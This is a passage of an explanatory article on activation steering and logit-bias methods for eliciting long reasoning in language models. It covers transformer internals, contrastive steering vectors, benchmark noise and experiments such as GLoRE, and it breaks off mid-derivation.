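# Activation steering for eliciting reasoning in language models, compared with control of the output logits

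## How a model produces its next word, and where one can intervene

Activation steering changes what a large language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers first used it to shift a model's tone, topic or honesty. More recently, they have used it to make ordinary models reason at length by planning, checking intermediate results and going back when an approach fails. Competing methods aim for the same behaviour by changing the scores that a model gives to its possible next words. Understanding the difference requires a rough idea of how a model gets from a text to its next word.

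### Following one token

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, a sampling program draws one, and the model runs again on the text with that token added. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Several of the experiments use Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba with about 32 billion parameters, and it will serve as the example here. *Reviser* (2026) lists its dimensions as 64 layers, vectors of 5,120 numbers, 27,648 neurons per layer and 152,064 entries in the output.

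Suppose the model is halfway through an algebra problem and has just written a full stop. It looks up the full stop's embedding, a learned list of 5,120 numbers, and this list is the starting value of the hidden state at that position. Each layer then adds to the hidden state twice, once from an attention block and once from a feed-forward block. In a slightly simplified form of the notation that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, use:

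$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l, \qquad x_l = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}_l(x_l^{\text{mid}})$$

The running total is also called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added, and that what enters it stays there unless a later layer removes it. Steering relies on this, since a vector that a researcher adds at layer 20 is carried forward to later layers in the same way as layer 20's own output.

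One position affects another only through attention. Each attention head assigns a weight to every position up to and including the current one, then adds a weighted mix of information from their hidden states to the current position's hidden state. This is how the full stop's vector gets information about the problem statement and the equation before it, perhaps including an arithmetic error.

The feed-forward block processes each position separately. Each neuron computes a single number $n_u$ from the hidden state and adds its own fixed vector $w_u$, multiplied by that number, so the block's output is $\sum_u n_u w_u$. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) treats these neurons as a kind of memory, in which a pattern in the text activates a neuron whose vector favours certain next tokens. For example, one neuron responds to phrases about a period of time that end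 in "a", and its vector favours "while". Amplifying a neuron by doubling $n_u$ does nothing where $n_u$ is zero, so the effect depends on the text, whereas a fixed steering vector is added at full size whatever the text.

After the last layer the unembedding turns the 5,120 numbers into 152,064 logits, and the softmax function turns logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

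*Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model is most likely to write "Now" or "We" next, where a reasoning model would write "Wait" and reconsider. If these were the only three possible tokens, with hypothetical logits of 3, 2 and 1, softmax would give "Now" a probability of 67%, "We" 24% and "Wait" 9%. Adding 2 to the logit of "Wait" would make "Wait" and "Now" equally likely, at 42% each. Adding 2 to all three logits would leave the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

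### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models

A base model is trained only to continue text. Qwen2.5 learned this from 18 trillion tokens. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to answer requests. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes this further training as supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates over a million example answers, followed by two stages of reinforcement learning, which makes better-rated answers more likely.

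A reasoning-trained model writes a long chain of thought before it answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way of getting there in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It took a base model, sampled 16 attempts at each question, and rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set format. How hard training pushes toward an attempt depends on its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

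If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and correctness alone counts, each right one gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Nobody showed this model, R1-Zero, how to check its work, but its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. DeepSeek-R1 itself came from a longer pipeline that also used example traces.

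Supervised distillation takes less compute than reinforcement learning. A smaller model is trained to imitate the traces of a finished reasoning model. DeepSeek made its R1-Distill models this way, from about 800,000 examples. Reinforcement learning is therefore a poor test of whether something is a reasoning model, since Qwen2.5's instruction-tuned models were trained with it and a distilled reasoning model need not be. Distillation can work with very little data. Zhang and colleagues measured 14.6% on AIME 2024 for Qwen2.5-32B and 32.9% for s1.1-32B, a related model fine-tuned on only 1,000 reasoning traces. It is hard to learn much new mathematics from so few examples, which is one reason to think that the base model already has a good part of the skill and that a lighter intervention than training might bring it out.

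Most strong models in 2026 have been trained to reason. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Phi-4-reasoning, Qwen3 and gpt-oss among the open ones. Even very small reasoning models outperform older general models. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B scores between 43% and 48% on AIME 2024, about three times the score of Qwen2.5-32B, which has about twenty times as many parameters, though Qwen3-1.7B was allowed longer outputs. Elicitation experiments mostly use Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models because these still have reasoning ability that training hasn't already brought out. The experiments are evidence about how elicitation works, but their scores don't measure what current models can do.

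### Three places to intervene

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) groups the ways of influencing a trained model by where they act: on the weights, the decoding step, the prompt, the token embeddings, or the activations (here, the hidden states). Changing the weights is training. The practical options that leave the weights unchanged are to intervene on the hidden states, the logits or the text.

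Changing hidden states or amplifying neurons requires white-box access. This means either running the model oneself or using a host that lets users read and overwrite vectors during the computation.

Changing logits requires logit access, which means being able to read the full list of next-token scores at every step and alter it before sampling. The crudest method suppresses particular words. *Don't Overthink It* (Yue, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes NOWAIT, which gives "wait" and similar tokens a large negative logit, so a reasoning model almost never writes them and stops going back over its earlier reasoning. Logit arithmetic is subtler because it shifts all the scores at once, by amounts computed from two smaller models.

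Text-only access allows prompting, for instance with a worked example of long reasoning. Budget forcing also requires some control over decoding, but not access to the logits. It replaces the token that would end the answer with a word such as "Wait" and lets the model continue.

Zhang and colleagues call a model "black-box" when users can access its logits but nothing deeper, while many other writers reserve the term for models that only exchange text. A method that is "black-box compatible" in the first sense may therefore be useless to someone who has only a chat window. The example of logit access that Zhang and colleagues give is a setting in OpenAI's interface that lets users boost or suppress chosen tokens, which is less access than reading the whole list of scores. This example may not reflect what commercial interfaces permit today.

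Where one intervenes also affects how the intervention can influence later tokens. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) compares steering with prompting because both influence later tokens through attention: later positions attend to the changed hidden state as they would to an added prompt. A changed logit affects later tokens only if it changes which token is chosen. Steering could therefore do more than favour certain words, but experiments are needed to show whether it does.

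### How to compute a contrastive direction

Most steering vectors in this field come from one recipe. Collect two sets of text that differ in the behaviour of interest and in as little else as possible. Run the model over both and record the hidden states at some layer $l$, at chosen tokens. Average each set, subtract one mean from the other, and add the result back, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, while the model writes something new:

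$$v_l = \bar{h}_l^{+} - \bar{h}_l^{-}, \qquad h_l \leftarrow h_l + \alpha v_l$$

With a negative $\alpha$ the same vector should suppress the behaviour.

The recipe does not specify the layer, the strength or the token positions, and researchers mostly choose them by trial and error. The strength $\alpha$ needs the most care. Transformers rescale the hidden state before each block processes it, so the effect depends on the size of $\alpha v_l$ relative to the hidden state it is added to. A value of $\alpha$ that has no effect in one model can therefore ruin the text in another.

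Activation steering predates its use for reasoning. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) traces it to Subramani and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that vectors could alter generated text without changing the model's weights. They found each vector by gradient descent. Turner and colleagues introduced a simpler method, Activation Addition, which subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "Love" and "Hate", and adds the scaled difference at chosen positions of the new prompt. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by current standards, over 90% of completions mentioned weddings when a "weddings" vector was added at the best layer, compared with about 2% without it. However, a vector made from a single pair is noisy, and the method did not work reliably for every behaviour or prompt.

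A few months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, distinguished reading a concept from hidden states from controlling it, and warned that a direction that works for one may fail for the other. They usually computed their reading vectors from 5 to 128 stimuli, taking the first principal component of the paired differences (the direction along which the differences vary most) rather than their average. They also tried contrast vectors, computed during generation by running the same input under two opposed prompts. These were specific to each input and steered considerably better, but required extra computation for every answer.

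*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, end of 2023) introduced a method that returned to plain averages, but over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, where the activations are recorded. The method then adds the vector at every position after the user's prompt. A sweep over all layers found the strongest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and layers 14 and 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. In the larger model, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting the vector lowered it to 0.45. The sycophancy vector hardly changed the sycophancy score on the same kind of test. Large multipliers made the free-form text visibly worse, so the researchers kept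 to a modest range.

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes other ways to obtain steering vectors besides subtracting means. An optimiser can train them, or they can be taken from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that split hidden states into many separate features.

The recipe's weak point is its requirement that the two sets differ in as little else as possible, because any other systematic difference also ends up in the vector. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their hidden states by whether the answer letter was A or B, but separation by behaviour only appeared about a third of the way up the layers. *AutoLexSteer* cites evidence that hand-written contrasts can pick up such shortcuts instead of the intended mechanism. This problem is especially awkward for reasoning, because passages in which a model backtracks are full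 of "wait" and "alternatively". A direction computed from them might represent the act of reconsidering, or mostly those words.

### Benchmarks and their noise

The experiments measure success mainly by the share of correct final answers on five public tests.

| Benchmark | Content | Questions | One question is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems | 1,319 | 0.08 points |
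| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics of mixed difficulty | 500 | 0.2 points |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level biology, chemistry and physics | 198 | 0.5 points |
| AMC23 | American competition problems from 2023 | 40 | 2.5 points |
| AIME, one year | Harder American competition problems | 30 | 3.3 points |

The problem counts for AMC23 and AIME are from *VAR-MATH* (2025), but *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) uses an AMC23 set of 83 problems.

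Small gains on AIME are weak evidence of improvement. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points in single-run accuracy, with AIME and AMC23 the worst affected. Averaging several runs per question helps, but with eight runs *Stepwise Think-Critique* still found a standard deviation of 2.0 points around a mean of 27.7% on AIME 2024. If two methods each have that much noise, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a three-point improvement could easily be due to chance. More runs can reduce this error, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) notes large differences in performance from one year's AIME to another's.

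Length limits also affect measured scores. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* reports that Qwen3-1.7B wrote around 18,000 tokens per AIME 2024 problem on average. Zhang and colleagues stopped every model at 8,192. Such a cap probably lowers a reasoning-trained model's score more than a base model's, which narrows the gap between them and makes any intervention on the base model appear to close a larger share of it.

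Some studies report pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. The usual estimate, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), draws $n$ samples, counts the $c$ correct ones and works out how often a random choice of $k$ would contain none of them:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When 4 of 16 answers are correct, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is 73%. If steering raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large $k$, the model has probably become more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. A rise at large $k$ would mean that it now solves problems it hardly ever got right before.

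## What adding a vector does to the output probabilities

The effect of a steering vector is easiest to calculate when it is added after the last layer. Let $W$ be the unembedding and $h$ the last hidden state, and ignore for now the rescaling that comes just before the unembedding. The logits are then $Wh$, and steering turns them into

$$W(h + \alpha v) = Wh + \alpha Wv$$

The second term, $\alpha Wv$, doesn't contain $h$, so the change to each token's logit doesn't depend on the text. Last-layer steering is therefore a fixed logit bias. Someone with access only to the logits could get identical output by adding $\alpha Wv$ to them at every step.

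Most logit biases can't be produced by adding a vector $v$. In Qwen2.5-32B, a logit bias has 152,064 numbers, but $v$ has only 5,120. Setting $v$ to the row of $W$ for "Wait" raises the logit of "Wait", but it also raises the logits of all tokens with similar rows, probably including "wait" and "Hold".

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple case in which a model labels a pair of sentences "entailment" or "contradiction". If $v$ points along the difference between the two labels' rows, steering shifts the gap between their logits by a constant. The experiment compared steering at layer 13, well before the output, with a bias of 3.0 on the label logits. The two interventions gave nearly the same answers, with an agreement score of at least 0.94 out of 1 under random sampling. For a task that needs only one label, steering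 at an earlier layer can therefore be roughly equivalent to biasing the logits.

The rescaling makes the result approximate even at the last layer, because the effect of $\alpha v$ again depends on its size relative to $h$.

### The same bias in two contexts

Adding the same bias to a token's logit can change its probability by different amounts, depending on the starting logits. Suppose the only possible next tokens are "Wait", "So" and "Therefore", with logits of 2.0 for "So" and 1.5 for "Therefore". The table shows how a bias on "Wait" changes the probabilities when its own logit starts at 1.0 and when it starts at −4.

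| Starting logit of "Wait" | Probability with no bias | With +1.5 | With +6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| −4.0 | 0.0015 | 0.007 | 0.51 |

A bias of 1.5 multiplies the odds of "Wait" by $e^{1.5}$, about 4.5, in both rows. This makes "Wait" the most likely token in the first row but has almost no visible effect in the second. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) note in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that the effect of the last-layer vectors they trained to improve reasoning also depends on the starting logits.

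This is a problem for anyone who wants a model to reconsider at the right moments. If the second row describes a model that has just made an undetected arithmetic error, raising the probability of reconsidering to 50% takes a bias of about 6.5. The same bias would make the model write "Wait" 99% of the time in the first context, whether or not there was an error there.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, derive the ideal correction to the logits. It produces the policy that earns the most reward $r$ while staying close to the original model, with a constant $\tau$ setting how much closeness matters. The correction adds $\log Z$ to the logit of token $y$, where $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\tau}$ over the original model's possible continuations after $y$. "Wait" should therefore get a boost wherever writing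 it tends to lead to a correct answer. A fixed bias matches this ideal only if the differences between the tokens' corrections are the same in every context.

If they are only roughly the same, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the fixed bias improves the average reward by at least

$$\frac{V_0}{R}\left(1 - e^{-R/\tau}\right) - R\,\varepsilon\sqrt{T/8}$$

where $R$ is the range of the reward, $V_0$ is its average variance under the original model and $T$ is the length of the output in tokens. When answers are simply right or wrong, $R$ is 1 and $V_0$ is at most 0.25. For a chain of thought of 8,192 tokens the square root is 32, so the formula guarantees an improvement only if $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.008, which is very strict for an error measured over the whole vocabulary. A fixed bias may still help in practice, but this theory gives little reason to expect it for long reasoning.

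Cohen and colleagues measured a small improvement from a learned bias, which raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,000 competition problems from 30.3% to 33.1%. The bias mainly favoured layout, mathematical delimiters, digits and a string that ends the answer. If we ignore the rescaling, a last-layer steering vector adds a fixed bias to the logits, so it can do no better than the best fixed bias.

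### Steering before the last layer

A vector added at layer 20 not only travels up the residual stream to the unembedding but also changes what the later blocks add. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, separate the two. In slightly rearranged notation, the steered logits are

$$z(\alpha) = W\,\text{Norm}\big(h_L + \alpha v + R(\alpha)\big)$$

where $h_L$ is the final hidden state without steering and $R(\alpha)$ now stands for the change in what the later blocks add. Without $R(\alpha)$, this would be the last-layer case again.

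The feed-forward blocks show why $R(\alpha)$ depends on the text. In most current models a neuron's value is a product $\phi(g)\,u$, in which the block computes both $g$ and $u$ from the hidden state and $\phi$ acts as a gate. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, derive the effect of a small change to the hidden state. For a single neuron it is approximately

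$$\phi'(g)\,u\,\Delta g + \phi(g)\,\Delta u$$

A fixed steering vector produces much the same $\Delta g$ and $\Delta u$ everywhere, but $\phi'(g)\,u$ and $\phi(g)$ depend on the context, so a neuron with a closed gate hardly responds, while one with an open gate may respond strongly. In principle, a constant vector could make "Wait" more likely after an error than after a correct step if the later layers already process the two situations differently.

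Steering also resembles a very restricted form of training. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, write a linear layer as $Ah + b$, where $A$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a constant bias. Fine-tuning can change both, and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains fewer parameters, adds a low-rank matrix to $A$. Steering changes only $b$, so it adds the same vector to every hidden state at that layer, whereas a change $\Delta A$ adds $\Delta A\,h$, which varies with the input. In Qwen2.5-32B, a steering vector for one layer has 5,120 adjustable numbers, and separate vectors for every layer have about 330,000 in total.

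Adila and colleagues report that steering came within 0.2 to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning on average, while training 0.04% of the parameters. Their interventions were small learned functions of the hidden state, so the result may not hold for a fixed vector.

Sinii and colleagues trained a separate fixed vector for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured the change each one caused at later layers. One layer later, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every token (cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). It then drifted, and became more uniform again near the output. The average changes that reached the unembedding from different layers had cosines of at least 0.75 with each other, but only about 0.21 with the last-layer vector. Much of an early vector's effect may therefore still be a common bias on the output, although a different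 one from the bias that training finds at the last layer. These averages don't measure how much the remaining, context-dependent part of the effect matters for accuracy.

### What later tokens can read

A transformer normally doesn't recompute earlier positions when it produces a new token. At each layer, every position has a key, which helps determine how much later positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information they receive from it. The software keeps both in memory as the key-value cache.

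Suppose a model runs twice on the same text, once with a logit bias and once with steering at layer 20, and both runs draw "So" as the next token. The logit bias leaves the key-value cache the same as with no intervention, because the cache then depends only on the text. Steering changes the keys and values from layer 21 upwards, and every later token can attend to them. Steering after the last layer doesn't change the cache, because no later attention block uses that hidden state.

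Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, tested this route on its own. They built contrasting prompts whose worked examples either included reasoning steps or gave only the answers, then averaged the differences in keys and in values between the two kinds of prompt. After the model processed a question, they added these averages once to the keys and values stored at a single prompt position, and made no further changes during generation. They had to append a neutral token, such as a newline, because only later positions can attend to the edited one.

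A single change to the cache raised the accuracy of all six models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, by 0.9 to 5.0 points when the most likely token was chosen at each step. On GSM8K, the changes in accuracy ranged from −1.4 to +0.8 points. The settings were tuned for each model and dataset, so the smaller differences mean little. Still, the experiment shows that changing the cache once can alter later reasoning without directly changing the logits.

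Ordinary steering adds the vector again at every new token, while the earlier additions continue to affect later tokens. Belitsky and colleagues argue that this build-up is one reason the method is so sensitive to the steering strength.

Nor does the cache necessarily make the effect depend on context. If the vector is present at every position, and we again ignore rescaling, a head with value matrix $V$ and attention weights $a_j$ passes on

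$$\sum_j a_j (h_j + v)V = \sum_j a_j h_j V + vV$$

because the weights sum to 1. The extra term is a constant again. Sinii and colleagues found something close to this at the second-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Steering the queries or keys of any single head there had little effect, and the gain came through the values of one head and the feed-forward block. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, no single head accounted for the part of the gain that went through attention.

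### How the strength changes the probabilities

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which contrastive steering can be worked out exactly. It has no attention or feed-forward blocks. Each context $j$ has its own freely trained vector $h_j$, its logits are $\ell_j = Wh_j$, and training has made its probabilities match the training data perfectly. A concept is a set of tokens, with no overlap between concepts. The steering vector is the usual difference of means, here between $q$ contexts that show the concept (the set $P$) and $q$ that don't (the set $N$). Since everything is linear, steering gives

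$$W(h_j + \alpha v) = \ell_j + \frac{\alpha}{q}\left(\sum_{i \in P} \ell_i - \sum_{i \in N} \ell_i\right)$$

In this model, adding a contrastive direction is the same as adding the average difference between the logits in two kinds of context. The new probability of a token $z$ is proportional to

$$p(z \mid j)\, e^{\alpha M(z)}$$

where $M(z)$ is the average log-probability of $z$ in the concept contexts minus its average in the others. For example, if "Wait" typically has a probability of 9% where a model is about to backtrack and 2% elsewhere, then $M$ is $\ln(4.5)$, or about 1.5. With $\alpha = 1$ and $M = 0$ for the other two tokens, this gives exactly the +1.5 column in the table above.

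Logit arithmetic adds a difference of logits too, but it takes the difference between two models in the current context:

$$z^{\text{target}} + \alpha\left(z^{\text{guider}} - z^{\text{guider before reasoning training}}\right)$$

The software recomputes this at every step, so it could correct "Wait" by +6.5 after a slip and by zero after a sound step. Contrastive steering in the simplified model always applies the same average correction. Logit arithmetic can therefore come closer to the ideal correction of Cohen and colleagues, if the small guider identifies the right moments. In a real model, the effect of steering before the last layer can also vary with context, but only through later layers that nobody has trained to use the vector.

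Suppose $M$ in the exponential formula is 1.5 for "Wait" and 2 for "Alternatively". As $\alpha$ grows, "Wait" at first becomes more likely relative to "So" and "Therefore", but it becomes less likely relative to "Alternatively" throughout, and its own probability eventually falls. The probabilities of most tokens peak in this way, and only those of tokens with the highest $M$ keep rising. The probability of the concept as a whole follows an S-shaped curve. Under the theorem, a small amount of steering in either direction also raises the model's prediction error on its training data, in proportion to $\alpha^2$.

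A model that matches its training data perfectly can only get worse at predicting that data if its probabilities change. Eliciting reasoning means deliberately moving away from typical text, and that last theorem does not show whether this makes the answers better or worse.

In tests on eleven language models, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the peaks, the rise in prediction error around $\alpha = 0$, and mostly S-shaped curves for concepts such as "joy" and "evil". At very large strengths, the rescaling makes the next-token probabilities depend only on $v$ and no longer on the prompt. The tokens that dominated at large $\alpha$ were the ones with extreme values of $M$ when the researchers steered at the final layer, but generally not when they steered at a middle layer. So the exact account in terms of logit differences seems to fit the end of the network better than the middle, where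 researchers often steer.

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives a similar formula for whole concepts. Assuming that concepts correspond to nearly perpendicular directions, it finds that steering with strength $m$ adds $a \cdot m$ to a concept's log-odds, where $a$ doesn't depend on the input. Xu and colleagues measured this in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that the log-odds changed roughly linearly at small strengths, then curved and leveled off. Coherent, on-task output was most likely near zero strength and became less likely as steering grew stronger in either direction. They found similar curves for LoRA and for direct weight changes.

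### Predicting where steering works

If steering works mainly by favouring tokens, it should be possible to predict from the unembedding which directions will be effective. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested this with the logit lens, applying the unembedding to each layer's hidden states on prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and counting how often the correct next token ranked first. Billa then steered with the mean hidden state for one answer minus the mean for the others, and measured how much the probability of that answer rose.

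In five models (Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B), the best logit-lens score at any layer correlated with the largest steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91 (rank correlation, where 1 is perfect) across 24 sets of prompts with two possible kinds of answer. The score also helped to choose which layer to steer, as layers' scores correlated with their steering effects at 0.63 to 0.92.

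Part of the first correlation comes from concepts that the logit lens can't read and steering doesn't affect. Without these concepts, the correlation drops to about 0.5 in Pythia and Gemma but stays at 0.84 or more in the other three models. Depth also explains part of the agreement between layers, since both quantities tend to rise towards the output. In Gemma, controlling for depth reduced the pooled correlation from 0.78 to 0.51.

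Billa's explanation is that the readout is roughly linear, so the effect of steering depends on which tokens the steering direction favours under the unembedding. The exceptions support this. For odd and even numbers, the logit lens was right 27% of the time, yet steering had almost no effect, and "odd" ranked only 13,440th among the tokens the direction favoured. For gender, the direction did favour "she", but that token already had a probability of about 0.4. A trained classifier was a poorer guide to where steering would work, because it could tell the answers apart with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing.

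These results are good evidence that steering acts largely as a token bias when the task is to produce one factual word. They can't settle the question for long reasoning, because a one-token test doesn't show how stored keys and values affect later tokens. It is also unclear which token a "backtracking" direction should favour. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) applied the logit lens to vectors trained on GSM8K and found words about checking and validating at layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but a vector that the lens maps to relevant words might still act mainly through the later blocks.

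### From token probabilities to correct answers

This theory only describes which tokens become more likely. It can explain why a model writes "Wait" more often, but whether the model then finds its mistake depends on what it computes afterwards. A model that reconsiders a correct step may end up replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured both behaviour and accuracy in *RealControlBench*. In one test, they used a contrastive direction to shorten Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's reasoning on MATH-500. The reasoning became 19% shorter, but accuracy fell from 50.6% to 30.6%. In another test, they computed directions from correct GPT-5.1 solutions and the steered model's own attempts. For Qwen3-8B, the difference of means raised accuracy on 280 held-out MATH-500 problems from 81.4% to 83.9%, or seven more problems, but did not change accuracy on AMC23 or AIME 2024.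 The same method lowered Llama's MATH-500 accuracy by 2.5 points.

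## Experiments that elicit long reasoning with contrastive directions

Computing a contrastive direction for reasoning requires choosing what to contrast. *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering* (Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich, 2025) compared problems that a model solved with problems that it got wrong. GLoRE, the method in *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared long reasoning traces with ordinary short ones.

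### Correct and incorrect answers

Højer and colleagues used three tasks of increasing difficulty. In indirect object identification, a prompt such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to" should be continued with "Mary". The bAbI task requires a short deduction, for instance that if Gertrude is a mouse and mice are afraid of wolves, then Gertrude is afraid of wolves. GSM8K requires several calculations. The two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, could perform only the first task, so the researchers used Mistral-7B-Instruct for the other two.

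For the positive examples, the researchers took problems that the model solved and recorded the hidden state at the last token. For the negative examples, they tried asking the model for a wrong answer, but a model that gives a wrong answer on request may be reasoning well. They instead used either problems the model had got wrong or strings of 75 random characters. From the paired differences they computed either the mean or the first principal component, which they scaled to about the length of a typical hidden state. They then added the vector at the middle layer, with strengths $\alpha$ from −1 to 1 for Pythia and −3 to 3 for Mistral.

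The gains, which Højer and colleagues plot as curves, were small. They call the improvement in Pythia-2.8B slight, and the average probability of the correct name hardly changed. Steering helped mainly when the two names came in one order, so the vector may have encoded the position of the name more than any reasoning about it.

In Mistral, accuracy rose on both bAbI and GSM8K, but the gain on GSM8K came from subtracting the vector that was meant to represent success. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, so the model did not necessarily improve by moving away from correct reasoning, but both the sign and the strength had to be found by trial. The curve of GSM8K accuracy against steering strength was jagged, and the best strength, −2.6, was chosen using the test questions themselves, so part of the peak is probably luck.

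At that strength, steering changed some answers. One problem asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half as much white. Without steering, Mistral added 2 and ½ and answered 2.5. With steering, it first worked out that half of 2 is 1, and answered 3. But at a strength of 3, steering spoiled a correct solution to another problem, because the model now calculated 180 reduced by 30% as 120 instead of 126. Any disturbance will correct some answers and spoil others, so such examples show that the text stays coherent but not that the direction represents good reasoning.

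The bAbI vector raised GSM8K accuracy by almost as much as GSM8K's own vector, and the GSM8K vector also helped on bAbI. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that the vectors capture something general about how the model handles reasoning tasks. *Improving reasoning in language models via representation engineering*, a plain-language summary by Højer, goes further and suggests that reasoning is not different in kind from the other processing that steering can alter. However, steering in almost any direction might also help a little if one tries many strengths and picks the best.

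Comparing the vector with random directions of the same length would test this. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in Qwen3-14B in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, using vectors that pointed from one type of reasoning task to another. Steering recovered 40.0% accuracy with these vectors and an average of 31.7% with random ones. The reported p-value of 0.286 implies that 5 of the 20 random directions did at least as well as the task vectors.

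Wang and Lei (2026), in *Knowledge Vector of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, give another reason for caution. They trained separate vectors for deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation), again from successes and failures. The three vectors were nearly perpendicular, yet each raised the GSM8K accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 76.3% to between 77.8% and 78.3%. The gain therefore probably doesn't depend on the type of reasoning each vector is supposed to represent. Their gain on deduction was 6.3 points when the model always chose the most likely token, but only 2.5 points when they averaged over five sampled answers.

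Contrasting successes with failures also has its own confound. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* points out that if a model's mistakes are mostly on questions with one answer, the "success" vector encodes a preference for the other answer. Højer and colleagues recognised this risk and proposed balancing the answers among their positive examples. If the negative examples are random characters, the vector could simply represent the difference between text and gibberish.

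### Switching on step-by-step answers

Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, steered four base models with the difference in mean activations between answers that show their working and answers that don't, as a baseline for their own method. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 11.3% to 13.4% for Mistral-7B, from 21.6% to 23.6% for Gemma-7B and from 49.3% to 50.6% for Qwen1.5-4B, but lowered it from 5.7% to 5.4% for Phi-1.5. They fixed the steering strength at 1 for every model, so these results may understate what the vector can do. Their own method, which adjusts the hidden state by gradient steps whenever a classifier detects no reasoning, reached 17.2% on Mistral-7B.

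The gains can be much larger when the starting prompt makes the model answer immediately. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 24.5% on GSM8K with direct answers. Adding the mean difference between its hidden states under step-by-step and direct prompts raised this to 68.4%. But asking for step-by-step reasoning gave 79.3%, and the same steering method barely changed Qwen3-4B's score, from 34.5% to 34.6%. Getting a model to show its working is therefore a weak test of steering, since a prompt does it more reliably. A method that elicits long reasoning should improve on a model that already works step by step.

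### How GLoRE works

Tang and colleagues used this harder baseline. Their method, GLoRE, adds two vectors to the hidden states, one for long reasoning in general and one for the specific kind of problem. The example traces come from STILL-2, an open dataset distilled from the early reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview. They drew 100 examples each from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. In mathematics, the ordinary traces average 401 tokens and the long ones 2,628.

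The long-reasoning vector uses only the mathematics examples. For each question $x_i$, the model that they want to steer reads the question followed by the long trace $l_i$, and separately the question followed by the ordinary trace $s_i$. If $R(\cdot)$ is the hidden state at the last token in a chosen layer, the vector is the average difference over $n$ questions:

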